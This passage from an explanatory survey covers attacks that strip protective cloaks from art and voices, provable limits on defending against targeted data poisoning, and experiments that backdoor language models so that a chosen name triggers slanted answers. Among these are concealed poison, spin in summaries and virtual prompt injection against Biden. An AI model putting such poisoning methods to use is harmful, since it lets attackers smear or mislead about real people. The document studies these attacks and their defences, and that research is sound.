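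Glaze also did worse than expected when nobody tried to remove it. Raters preferred 30% of the imitations made from Glazed art, but the original results implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues think this is probably because they used a standard fine-tuning program that differed slightly from the one in the Glaze tests. Dora can't control which program an imitator uses.

The raters were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that showed the tools' limits. Protection also varied a lot among the ten artists, and an artist cannot check how well a cloak protects her own style.

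These cleaning methods do not require the imitator to know which pictures are cloaked. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a trainer can also identify the cloaked pictures. Because the cloaking tools are free, the researchers could make as many cloaked pictures as they needed to train a model to recognise and remove the added pattern. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. The filters tested in the Nightshade paper, which looked for general anomalies rather than the pattern of a particular tool, had caught less than half of the poison while also rejecting 10% of the clean pictures.

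By 2026, imitators did not need a specialised program to remove protective noise from images. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) prompted ordinary image-to-image models, which redraw a picture according to a written request, to remove the noise. Their eight case studies covered six protection schemes. Four are watermarks or tracing marks, which help people identify a picture later but do not stop a model from learning from it. The other two are Mist and UnGANable, which is a cloak meant to prevent the manipulation of faces. The study did not test Glaze or Nightshade.

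UnGANable originally prevented every attempt to reconstruct the right face in the test set. Redrawing the images raised the success rate to 78%, but simple smoothing had already raised it to 63%, so this cloak was already fragile. To test Mist, the researchers fine-tuned a generator on 19 cloaked paintings by Van Gogh. An automatic classifier ranked his style among its top three guesses for 1% of the resulting pictures, and for 75% when the paintings had been redrawn first. Even with redrawing, his style was the top guess only 4% of the time, so the imitations were still far from perfect.

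In another test with Mist, volunteers judged pictures of cats. After OpenAI's GPT-4o had redrawn the cloaked source pictures, more than 80% of the results seemed more faithful to the request than results from uncloaked pictures. After LightShed had cleaned the pictures instead, raters preferred the results from uncloaked pictures more than 85% of the time. Only 21 people took part in the two studies, but the difference was large. LightShed's near-perfect score on Nightshade evidently doesn't mean that it can clean every kind of cloak.

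Newer image models generally removed more of the protection. Against UnGANable, an older version of Stable Diffusion succeeded 63% of the time and a newer one 78%. The imitator, like the oblivious trainer of face recognisers, therefore only has to wait for better models. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to compute an UnGANable cloak that takes the redrawing into account, but redrawing still defeated it on 83% of the 17 pictures they tested.

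### Edits of a single picture

An imitator can also give a generator one photograph of Dora and ask for a changed version, without any fine-tuning. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, found that a cloak may make such edits easier. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit thousands of pictures with and without protection, and measured how well each result matched the written request. With PhotoGuard, a cloak designed to prevent editing, edits of the protected version matched at least as well as edits of the original for 54% to 68% of ordinary photographs, and for 68% to 78% when the request was to change the artistic style. For artworks protected with Mist or Glaze, the figure was 54% to 57%.

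Their explanation is that the generator edits a picture by adding noise and then removing it, guided by the request. It replaces noisy areas with new content and leaves clean areas mostly unchanged. A cloak is a kind of noise, so it may give the request more influence over the result.

But an imitator also wants the edit to resemble the original picture. If somebody asks for Dora in a courtroom and gets a courtroom with a stranger in it, the edit matches the request fairly well, but the cloak has still protected her. *PREEMPT* (2026), a newer benchmark, measured similarity in content. Edits of unprotected pictures scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.47 for pictures cloaked with Mist and 0.45 for those cloaked with PhotoGuard. The two results are compatible if cloaks make a generator follow the request more closely and the original picture less. The earlier figures for Mist and Glaze are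 also close to the 50% expected if the cloak made no difference, and Glaze was never meant to prevent editing.

*PREEMPT* also found that the common processing pictures undergo when shared does not usually undo the protections it tested. A cloak can therefore survive being posted on social media and still fail against someone who tries to remove it.

### Voice cloaks

In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on AntiFake and two other voice cloaks, AttackVC and VoiceGuard. They cloned the voices of 25 people with up to six systems and checked how many clones passed as the real person in automatic speaker verification. They included a clone only if the version made from unprotected speech had passed at least one of two verification systems.

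They then cleaned the cloaked recordings, first with existing methods and then with a new two-step method. One model adds noise to the recording and then removes it, which also removes much of the cloak but blurs the voice. A second model restores the voice. It uses the spoken words as a guide because a cloak mainly changes who seems to be speaking and leaves the words almost intact. The table gives the share of clones that passed verification, with a range where the two systems differed.

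| Voice cloak | No cleaning | Best earlier cleaning method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16% | 40–45% | 66–76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 73–78% | 75–86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 66–71% | 72–83% |

AntiFake resisted the earlier methods best, but its average without cleaning combines very different results. At most 6% of clones passed from the four cloning systems whose workings were available for computing the cloak, compared with 33% to 46% from the other two. That protection against unknown systems is much weaker than the 95% reported in 2023, although the two studies may have counted success differently.

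Twenty listeners also found that clones made from the newly cleaned recordings sounded more like the real speaker than clones made after earlier cleaning methods. Fan and colleagues then computed a cloak using full knowledge of their own cleaning method, which a real user would rarely have. After cleaning, more than 80% of the clones still passed. These tests did not include *SafeSpeech*, a newer voice cloak that its developers describe as highly robust.

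### Which of the toolmakers' replies hold up

The makers of Glaze described it as a first step that might help artists until laws and regulations catch up, and warned that future methods might expose pictures already cloaked. They and other developers have three main arguments for continuing their work.

Developers can update the tools. After Hönig and colleagues disclosed their results, the Glaze team released version 2.1, which targets the cleaning methods in that study. In WashU's *Defending your voice against deepfakes*, AntiFake's co-developer Ning Zhang predicted in 2023 that the strategy would keep working even if the engineering had to change. He may be right about future recordings, but as with Fawkes, an update does not protect copies that other people have already saved. Even if Dora replaces the versions on her website, an internet archive may keep the earlier ones.

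The developers also argue that partial protection has value, and the Glaze test with a quarter of the pictures cloaked supports this. But the imitator in that test trained on all the pictures, and one who could tell which were cloaked would use only the others. In the Anti-DreamBooth experiments, similarity to the real person rose from 0.33 to 0.53 when two of the four photographs were uncloaked, and to 0.61 with three, almost the same as with no protection. A few seconds of clean speech are enough to clone a voice. *BlurGuard* (2025), which presents a newer cloak against AI editing, acknowledges that the cloak is useless once an unprotected copy of the picture is public.

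Partial protection makes more sense for style, because styles change faster than faces or voices. More than 81% of the artists in the Glaze survey said their style had changed during their career, and half of these were less worried about the theft of their old styles. Over 40% of those already online expected new work to make up at least a fifth of their posted art within a year. So an artist whose style is developing can benefit from cloaking new work with the latest tool, even if her old pictures are exposed.

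The third argument is that cloaks raise the cost of scraping. Many people have at least tried the tools. People downloaded Glaze 740,000 times by June 2023 and Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. The LightShed project page gives a combined total of over 8.8 million downloads by 2025. Downloads do not show how many pictures people cloaked, or whether any company scraped less as a result.

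Shan and colleagues make the most careful version of this argument in the Nightshade paper. Artists can ask companies not to use their work, but they cannot enforce the request or check whether a company has complied. If some of the pictures are poisoned, a company that ignores the request has to search millions or billions of pictures for poison or risk damaging its model. If it finds the poisoned pictures and removes them, it no longer trains on them, which is what the artists asked for.

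LightShed weakens this last point, because a company that can remove the poison can keep the picture. Still, a company with billions of pictures may discard Dora's few if that is cheaper than cleaning them. As long as discarding is cheaper, the cloak doesn't have to last forever, so this argument holds even for pictures that nobody can cloak again. It offers Dora little protection against an imitator who specifically wants her style, because that person needs her pictures and has only about 20 to clean.

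Cloaking can also harm its users. Among the artists in the Glaze survey who post their work online, 53% had already posted less or taken work down, or expected to. Hönig and colleagues worry that a tool that seems to work may persuade such people to publish pictures they would otherwise keep private.

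## What can be proved about protecting one target, 2021 to 2025

The filters, training methods and cloaks described so far were tested against particular opponents, and a new opponent could change the results. A theorem can cover every opponent with a given poison budget, including future ones. From 2021, several groups of theorists worked out how well any training method can protect a single target, and how much poison is enough to defeat every method.

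### The instance-targeted model

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, formalised the targeted attack that Barreno and colleagues had described in 2006. The training examples and one further example, the target, come at random from the same source. The poisoner sees all of them, including the target's correct answer, and can replace up to a share η of the training examples with anything. The learner, meaning the trainer's whole method, trains on the result without knowing the target. The poisoner wins if the finished model gets the target wrong.

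The error rate in these results is the share of targets on which the poisoner succeeds. Each target gets its own attack, so an error rate of 20% would mean that one person in five is vulnerable to an attack aimed at them alone, not that a single attack could hit them all.

This poisoner is much stronger than a stranger with a grudge against Dora Venn, because the stranger cannot read a company's whole dataset or delete true pages about her from the web. A method that withstands the theorists' poisoner should therefore withstand the stranger too, but an attack that works in theory may be impossible in practice.

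The results depend on how flexible the learner's set of possible rules is. Theorists measure this by the VC dimension, written d, which is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every combination of yes and no answers. For rules of the form "a clinic is busy if it has more than so many patients", d is 1, because moving the cut-off can give either answer for a single clinic, but no cut-off makes a smaller clinic busy and a larger one quiet. A model that can store a separate yes or no about each of 10,000 people has a d of at least 10,000, because it can store any combination of those answers.

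### Budgets that shrink as the data grow

Gao and colleagues proved that protection is possible if the poisoner's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Their learner splits n examples into about √(bn) parts, where b is the number of poisoned examples, trains a model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. With 1,000 poisoned examples out of a million, there are about 32,000 parts with 32 examples each, and the poison can reach at most 1,000 parts, or 3% of them. With 10,000 poisoned examples out of 100 million, there are a million parts with 100 examples each, and the poison can reach at most 1%. As the dataset grows, each model trains on more examples and the poison reaches a smaller share of the models, so the error goes to zero.

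A fixed number of poisoned documents, such as the roughly 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, makes up a smaller share of a dataset as it grows, so in principle a learner could resist them. But ordinary training does not split the data and vote. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of rules, whereas a larger scrape usually includes more people, many of them mentioned only a few times.

This kind of protection can fail completely if the poisoner controls a constant share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues proved this for classifiers that separate points with a flat surface. The poisoner flips the labels in a small region around the target, so that the data look exactly like honest data from a surface tilted to put the target on the wrong side. A learner that would find the tilted surface from honest data will also find it from the poisoned data, and misclassify the target. The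 attack works on almost every target, against any learner whose error on clean data would go to zero with enough examples.

In experiments, more accurate models, such as convolutional neural networks, could also be more vulnerable than simpler ones. The suggested explanation is that a model that partly memorises its data is easier to mislead about a single case. Regularisation did not make the models less vulnerable.

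### When a perfect rule exists

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, avoided this obstacle by allowing the learner a small permanent error, even on clean data. They assumed that some rule in the set gets every clean example right, and that the trainer chooses in advance the budget η to guard against. The learner cuts the data into about 7ηn parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote.

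The poisoner can change ηn examples, and so can reach at most about one part in seven. Each part contains about 1/(7η) examples, and a good method trained on that many clean examples gets at most a share 7ηd of targets wrong. If fewer than a sixth of the models were wrong about a target before the attack, then fewer than a third are wrong after it, and the majority is still right. Since the average share of wrong models is at most 7ηd, the share of targets on which a sixth or more are wrong can be at most six times that:

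error ≤ 6 × 7ηd = 42ηd.

The size of each part depends on η and not on n, so extra data add voters without making any of them better informed.

No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Hanneke and colleagues describe a source in which one person appears in most of the examples, and each of the others in a share η/2. Each of these rarer people has about ηn/2 examples, and the poisoner can change up to ηn, which is enough to rewrite all of one person's examples at least half the time. If the facts about different people are independent, the learner then has no evidence about that person and can only guess. The error is therefore at least ηd/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller. The people at risk are those with few enough examples for the poisoner to change them all.

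### When the evidence conflicts

Scraped documents often contradict one another, and when they do, no prediction rule is always right. Suppose a model is trained on patients' reviews of Dora and predicts whether the next patient will recommend her. If 60% of patients recommend her, the best possible rule always predicts yes and is wrong 40% of the time. Theorists measure a learner by its excess error, which is how much more often it is wrong than this best rule.

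A deterministic learner always produces the same model from the same data, so there is some point at which its prediction switches from no to yes, for example when half the reviews are positive. If patients' true opinions are balanced near that point, a small change to the reviews switches the prediction in either direction. The poisoner knows what the next patient will think and can make the model predict the opposite, which raises the error from just under 50% to nearly 100%. The attack requires changing only about 1/√n of the n reviews.

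Hanneke and colleagues proved that, for every deterministic learner, there is a source on which a poisoner can force at least about twice the best rule's error. But they built a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best rule's, plus a term of order dη. This learner can still do well when nearly all the documents agree.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learner can avoid the worst of this by making some choices at random. For a single person, it can pick about 1/η reviews at random and go with the majority. If 1% of the reviews are poisoned (η = 0.01), it picks 100, and about one of them is poisoned. Even when opinion is evenly divided, 100 reviews tie exactly only about 8% of the time, so one poisoned review seldom decides the result. The excess error is of order √η, which is 10% here.

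With a larger set of rules, the learner chooses rule h with a probability proportional to

e^(−tL(h)),

where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong, and the trainer sets t according to the budget. Replacing a share η of the examples changes L(h) by at most η, so the probabilities move only a little. The technique comes from differential privacy, like the noisy training described earlier. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors.

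Their guarantee holds even if the poisoner sees the learner's random numbers before choosing the poison. Suppose the clean reviews give a 60% probability of predicting yes, and the poison can lower this to 55%. The learner draws a random number between 0 and 1 and predicts yes if the number is below the probability. The poison changes the prediction only if the number lies between 0.55 and 0.60, which happens 5% of the time. A poisoner who sees the number knows in advance whether the attack will work, but cannot make it work more often. Against a deterministic learner, the worst case is a person whose reviews are balanced exactly at the point where the prediction switches. This learner draws its switching point at random after the clean reviews are fixed, so nobody's reviews can be reliably balanced on it.

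Collecting more data does not help if the poisoner's share stays the same. For any learner, there is a source on which a poisoner can force an excess error of order √(dη) again and again, however large the dataset becomes.

### People as coins

Chornomaz and colleagues explain the factor d with a problem about d coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. Every training example is a toss of a randomly chosen coin, and the poisoner can use the whole budget on one coin.

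People can take the place of the coins. Imagine 1,000,000 documents, each a review of one of 10,000 people, spread evenly so that everyone has 100. A budget of 0.001% is only 10 documents, but the poisoner can use them all on Dora, and they make up 10% of her record. In general, a share η of the whole dataset is a share dη of one person's record. Here

dη = 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1,

and the single-person result of order √η becomes √(dη).

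Changing ten documents matters mainly when the evidence is closely divided. If an attacker turns ten good reviews into bad ones, a record of 55 good and 45 bad becomes 45 good and 55 bad, which reverses the majority. A record of 95 good and 5 bad becomes 85 good and 15 bad, so a model that followed the majority would not change its prediction.

This argument has a gap, because a learner might use other people's documents to work out the truth about Dora. If almost every physiotherapist in the collection gets good reviews, a run of bad ones about her is less credible. Chornomaz and colleagues close the gap by choosing each person's true rate independently at random, so that one person's record gives no information about another's. Real people are more predictable than that, which probably helps the learner. But a specific claim, such as that Dora lost her licence in 2021, is hard to check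 against documents about other people.

The example illustrates the mechanism and does not measure any real model. Although √(dη) is about 0.32, this does not mean that a poisoner could mislead the model about 32% of people, because the bounds hide large constants. The proven upper limit on the excess error is

36√(dη) × log(e/(dη)),

which is far above 100% when dη is 0.1 and so guarantees nothing. The proven lower limit, √(dη)/36, is under 1%. For the upper limit to promise an excess error below 50%, the budget would have to be less than about a millionth of one person's record. The upper limit for the case with a perfect rule, 42ηd, comes to 420% in this example and is equally empty. The theorems establish how the risk grows with the poison budget and the number of people, but they say very little about its actual size.

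### Certificates from a vote

A trainer can also calculate a guarantee for one particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method that inspired the voting learners above. The method assigns each training example to one of k parts, using a formula that depends only on that example. It trains a separate model on each part and returns the answer with the most votes. Adding or deleting one example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote.

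Suppose 150 models identify a photograph as Dora and 60 as Alice. A planted example can at worst move one vote from Dora to Alice, which narrows the gap by two. The answer therefore survives

(150 − 60)/2 = 45

changes, or 44 if the system breaks ties in Alice's favour. Altering an existing picture counts as a deletion and an addition, so the certificate covers 45 planted pictures but only 22 altered ones.

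This guarantee holds against any kind of poison, and the trainer does not need a clean dataset to start from. If an attacker planted at most 45 of the pictures in the collection, the system would have given the same answer without them. A certified answer can still be false, and it will be if most of the honest sources are mistaken about Dora.

The main drawback is lost accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi got 70% accuracy with 50 parts, and could certify half of the test pictures against nine additions or deletions. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56%, and they could certify half of the pictures against only five. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) also reports a severe loss on a reduced-size version of ImageNet. A single model correctly identified 53% of the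 pictures, a vote of three models 36%, and a vote of 16 models 18%. Training all 16 took less time than training the single model, because each could be smaller, but classifying pictures took nearly six times as long.

These drawbacks are much harder to accept for a large language model. Its developers would have to divide the training text among many models, store them all and run every one for each answer. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that such methods can involve thousands of models, and potentially thousands of times more data than a single classifier needs. Dividing the data is also especially bad for someone like Dora. If five pages mention her, at most five of 250 models are trained on text that names her, and the rest would produce only guesses about her.

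Later work has made certificates more practical in some settings. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended them to generated text, where one changed word can alter everything after it. The method can certify that a given amount of poison will not make the system produce a particular harmful phrase, even if the poison might change other words. In backdoor tests, voting among several models cut the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. But the method covers only post-training data, not the scraped text used in pretraining, and running all the models for every answer is still slow.

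Trainers may also need fewer models than Levine and Feizi used. Their calculation assumes that one poisoned example can always change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculated how many false labels each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, models trained on ten parts of the data tolerated up to 26.5% more false labels than models trained on 1,000 parts. The 2026 paper's main results concern idealised networks of infinite width, and its certificates do not cover new, planted pictures or documents.

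### The lethal dose

Better voting methods may eventually reach a limit. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get a target right, then in a dataset of N examples no defence can tolerate more than about

N/n

poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. If the poisoner controls that many, a random selection of n examples will contain about one poisoned example, so the learner cannot count on finding n clean ones.

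Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for a few simplified problems. In one, which they call instance memorisation, every case has its own label and no case helps predict another. This is the closest of them to a collection of facts about separate people. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that there is no general proof. It also argues that the conjecture overestimates indiscriminate attacks, but this is not an objection to using it for attacks on one person.

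If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence, provided that each model learns as much as it can from its share of the data. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the kinds of random alteration made to the training pictures, which helped the models learn from fewer examples. The vote could then tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on a set of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. These results fit the conjecture but don't rule out a better defence.

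The conjecture concerns one target at a time, so different people have different limits. Suppose that 10,000 of a million documents mention a celebrity and five mention Dora, and that a learner needs at least one document that mentions a person to learn anything about them. It would need about 100 documents to get one that mentions the celebrity, and about 200,000 to get one that mentions Dora. The lethal dose would then be around 1,000,000/100 = 10,000 documents for the celebrity and 1,000,000/200,000 = 5 for Dora, or about the number of documents that mention each of them. A bigger scrape would raise Dora's limit only if it included more pages about her. More efficient learning might not help her much, since no method can deduce her licence history from documents about other people.

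All these limits assume that the poisoner can tamper with any example. Guarantees can be much stronger when the poisoner can't change part of the data. Levine and Feizi also considered a poisoner who could change the labels on pictures but not the pictures. Every model could then learn from all the pictures, and they had to divide only the labels among the models. With 1,000 parts, the system could certify half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures against 392 false labels, at an accuracy of 89%. An official register of physiotherapists might protect Dora in a similar way, if the trainer gave it more weight than the rest of the web.

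## Poisoning language models against a named person, 2020 to 2026

In the theorems, a model is either right or wrong about Dora Venn. A language model can also treat her unfairly without stating anything false, for instance by writing a hostile summary of every article about her. From 2020 onwards, researchers showed that poisoned training data could make a model behave this way when a chosen name appeared.

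Most of their experiments poisoned fine-tuning data rather than the scraped text used in pretraining. They usually targeted instruction tuning, a part of post-training in which a model learns from requests paired with good answers. Developers take many of these pairs from public collections, hired annotators or their own users, so an outsider may be able to contribute some. Fendley and colleagues call poison "concept poison" when its trigger is an idea, such as a subject or a style of writing. Their 2025 review found only four papers testing such poison in instruction tuning.

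### How a name becomes a trigger

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) first tested their attack on RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned on 67,439 labelled pieces of text to judge whether a text is positive or negative. One of their trigger phrases was the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die". When they added 50 negative sentences about the film to the training data with the label "positive", the model judged all 100 negative test sentences about it to be positive. Its accuracy on other text fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

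A trainer could find those 50 examples by searching for the title, so Wallace and colleagues also made poison that never mentions it. Their software started from similar sentences and swapped words one at a time. For each swap, it estimated whether training on the new sentence would still push a model towards the mistake, and continued until no part of the title remained. Fifty of these examples caused the mistake on 49% of the test sentences. As with gradient matching for pictures, a trainer could check every training text that mentions Dora and find nothing wrong.

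The concealed examples are hard to find by their wording, even though they are often garbled. When Wallace and colleagues ranked 6,970 training sentences by how unusual their wording was, the top 622 contained only 18 of the 50 concealed examples, partly because honest reviewers also write odd sentences. Looking for sentences whose embeddings were close to those of the misjudged test sentences worked better, but finding 42 of the 50 still meant inspecting 1,555 sentences, and the trainer would already have to know which title was affected.

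Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, moved on to Tk-Instruct, a family of models that can do many tasks. They trained on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets and poisoned five of these, using "James Bond" as the trigger. They then measured how often a model judged negative texts containing the name to be positive. With 100 wrongly labelled examples, a model with three billion parameters did so 92.8% of the time. With 100 correctly labelled examples the figure was 55.6%, and with 400 it was 77.6%.

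These are averages over 13 tasks that were not in the models' training data. Some of the tasks involved recognising insults or hate speech, so the poison had changed how the models responded to the name in general.

Wan and colleagues explain the mechanism with a much simpler model that gives every word a weight. It adds up the weights of the words in a text to get a score s, and estimates the probability that the text is positive as

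1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose the word weights in a scathing review of Dora's clinic add up to −3, and her name has no weight. The model gives the review a 5% probability of being positive. If poisoning raises the weight of "Dora Venn" to 2.5 and the review names her twice, the score rises to 2 and the probability to 88%. An attacker who wanted to hurt her would instead make the weight negative, so that the model classified praise of her as criticism.

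In this simple model, an example labelled "positive" that contains the name k times raises the name's weight in proportion to

k / (1 + e^s).

With k = 2, this is about 1.9 if the text scores −3 and about 0.09 if it scores 3. An example whose label contradicts its wording therefore pushes about 20 times as hard as one whose label fits, which is probably why the wrongly labelled poison worked so much better.

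The attack on SpamBayes relied on a similar effect. A large language model has no single weight for a name, but its internal representation of the name can become tied to a tone. Any ordinary question about Dora then sets off the behaviour. A defender searching for strange trigger strings will not find one, because the trigger is a name that belongs in the text.

Wan and colleagues also poisoned some of a model's 756 training tasks to try to make it fail at every task when the trigger appeared. When a text contained the trigger, the poisoned model's answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model. A chatbot poisoned this way against Dora might be unable to translate or summarise any page about her.

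The defences they tested weakened the attack but also lowered accuracy somewhat. One removed the training examples on which the model made the largest errors. Discarding 6.3% of the data this way removed half of the poison and lowered the rate of misjudgement to 35.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 3%. This defence depends on measuring the errors at the right moment. After six passes through the data, the model had learned the poison so well that removing half of it would have meant discarding 53% of the data. Another defence stopped training after two passes instead of ten, which lowered the rate of misjudgement to 21.4% and reduced accuracy by 4.5%.

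### Spin

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) studied models that still do their job but slant all their output about a chosen subject. They called this slant "spin". Their main example was BART, a 140-million-parameter model they trained to summarise news articles. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can favour the kinder or harsher ones without making an obvious mistake.

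Their main attack goes beyond data poisoning, because the attacker controls the training. Whenever the trigger appears in an article, a second model scores the tone of the summary, and the training software adjusts BART to move that score towards the attacker's target. With "Bolshevik" as the trigger and a positive slant as the target, the share of positive summaries rose from 41% to 65%, while a standard score for overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. The attack could also add a slant closer to a claim than a tone. When the attacker wanted summaries to imply a disaster, the share that did so rose by 38 percentage points.

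An attacker who can only supply data could use a spun model to write slanted summaries, then slip them into a dataset that other people train on. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this, the share of positive summaries rose by 12.5 points, about half as much as when the attacker controlled the training. They used a large amount of poison, adding 79,960 slanted summaries to 204,045 genuine ones, so that 28% of the total was poisoned.

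They propose a defence that inserts candidate names into ordinary texts and flags any name that changes the output unusually strongly. From a list of 40 company names, it correctly picked out "Twitter" as the trigger, although "Facebook" also got a high score, perhaps because the model represents the two names similarly. The defence can only find names on the list, and each extra name requires running the model on the whole test set again. A trainer might include politicians and large companies, but would have no reason to include Dora.

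### Steering answers about Joe Biden

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) needed far less poison. They wanted a chatbot to answer as if every question about Joe Biden came with a hidden instruction to describe him negatively. To make the poison, they had one model write varied questions about Biden and another answer them with that instruction added. They then deleted the instruction, which left ordinary questions paired with slanted answers.

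They added this poison to the training data of Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 pairs of requests and answers. They then asked it 200 new questions about Biden and had ChatGPT judge the tone of the answers. Alpaca trained without the poison gave no negative answers. The share of negative answers rose to 26% with 26 poisoned pairs, 40% with 52 pairs (0.1% of the data) and 44.5% with 520.

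Adding more poison had little effect, probably because some questions asked for plain facts or for Biden's achievements, where a negative answer would be out of place. Poisoning was more effective than openly instructing the model. When Yan and colleagues told the clean model to be negative about Biden, only 11% of its answers were negative.

The effect hardly spread to other people. With 520 poisoned pairs, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36%. Answers to general requests were about as good as before, but GPT-4 graded the quality of answers about Biden at 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3. Still, Yan and colleagues found the bias hard to recognise from the answers alone.

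Filtering the training data worked well against this attack. ChatGPT rated every pair for accuracy, and the trainer kept only those with high ratings. About 14 of the 520 negative pairs about Biden remained, and the model's answers returned nearly to normal. But the filter discarded more than 80% of the dataset, and it caught less of the positive poison. When the poisoned pairs praised Biden instead, about 106 of the 520 remained, perhaps because Alpaca's normal answers about him were already mostly positive. The filter might therefore miss an attack meant to promote someone even if it would stop one meant to discredit them.

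Asking a poisoned model to give unbiased answers was much less useful. Adding this request to each question had almost no effect on Alpaca's slant. It helped more with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, lowering the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, but a clean model's share was only 0.5%.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared 24 openly available models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. One of their datasets again concerned Biden. Up to 2% of its 5,000 examples were questions about him with hostile answers in the style of a Fox News personality. They point out that such bias could arise without an attacker, for instance if a company fine-tuned a model on news articles that mostly took one side.

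After five passes through the data, larger models had generally learned more of the bias, but the trend was modest. If the regression uses natural logarithms, a model ten times as large scored about 0.09 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. After one or two passes, the trend was not statistically significant.

In the Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger versions were probably less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this might be because of how its developers trained it, or because the smallest version was unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the Biden data was significant after every pass.

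The earlier studies give mixed results. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each.

| Study | Effect of the poison | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Negative texts judged positive | about 40% (770 million parameters) | nearly 100% (11 billion) |
| Wan and colleagues | Average loss of score across all kinds of task | 36.9 points (770 million) | 25.0 points (11 billion) |
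| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Increase in positive summaries | 24.6 points (140 million) | 19.8 points (406 million) |
| Yan and colleagues | Negative answers about Biden | 33.0% (7 billion) | 40.5% (65 billion) |

Part of the explanation may be that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern. A consistent tone towards one name is a pattern, whereas the poison that made Wan's models fail at everything had little to do with the requests. Yan and colleagues found something similar when they tried to make a model insert an irrelevant line into computer code. The larger model was harder to poison, perhaps because the line was effectively noise. A consistent smear of Dora is more like the slant against Biden, so a larger model would probably learn it at least as easily as a smaller one.

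This evidence is limited, partly because the open models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The lowest share of poison that Bowen and colleagues tested was also 0.5%, and they acknowledge that an attacker who posts material on the web might control a share that is orders of magnitude smaller. But when they fine-tuned the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the Biden data through OpenAI's service, both came close to the highest possible bias score. OpenAI's safeguards blocked a third model, GPT-4o mini, after the same training.

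### Making a model bring up a name

In these experiments, a name in the question triggered the behaviour. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) reversed this in *PoisonForge*, making a type of request the trigger and the name part of the answer. An attacker might use this to make a chatbot include Dora's name in every story it writes about fraud. The study used harmless tasks, such as writing a poem from a title.

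Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. They tested two kinds of poison. In one, every poisoned answer contained the same item, such as "Michael Jackson" or "1997". In the other, each poisoned answer contained some member of a category, such as male pop singers or years since 1970. This second kind counted as a success if the model's output contained any member of the category.

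In the poem task, with five mentions in each poisoned answer, "Michael Jackson" appeared in 50.4% of outputs on average, while targeting the category of singers succeeded in 12.7%. When the targets were years, the category had the higher rate, at 77.9% compared with 64.5% for "1997".

The poison contained only seven different years, but the models produced 39 on average, so they had learned a general rule about inserting a year. It also contained three singers, and the models mostly repeated those. Ten examples therefore seem enough to plant one person's name, but not to teach a model to name people of a certain kind. That is bad for Dora, because an attacker who wants to harm her doesn't need the model to generalise to other physiotherapists.

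Across all the items, mentioning the item once per poisoned answer instead of five times roughly halved the success rate. With a single mention, the singer's name appeared in 31.4% of answers of about 100 words but in only 2.4% of answers of about 1,000 words. When the task was to build a story around given facts, his name appeared in under 5% of one model's stories after ten poisoned examples and in nearly 29% after 20.

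The poison was also hard to notice. On other tasks, the planted items appeared in less than 0.5% of outputs on average, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point. Model size made no significant difference once Sun and colleagues accounted for the design of the poison, so it may matter less than the choice of poison and task.

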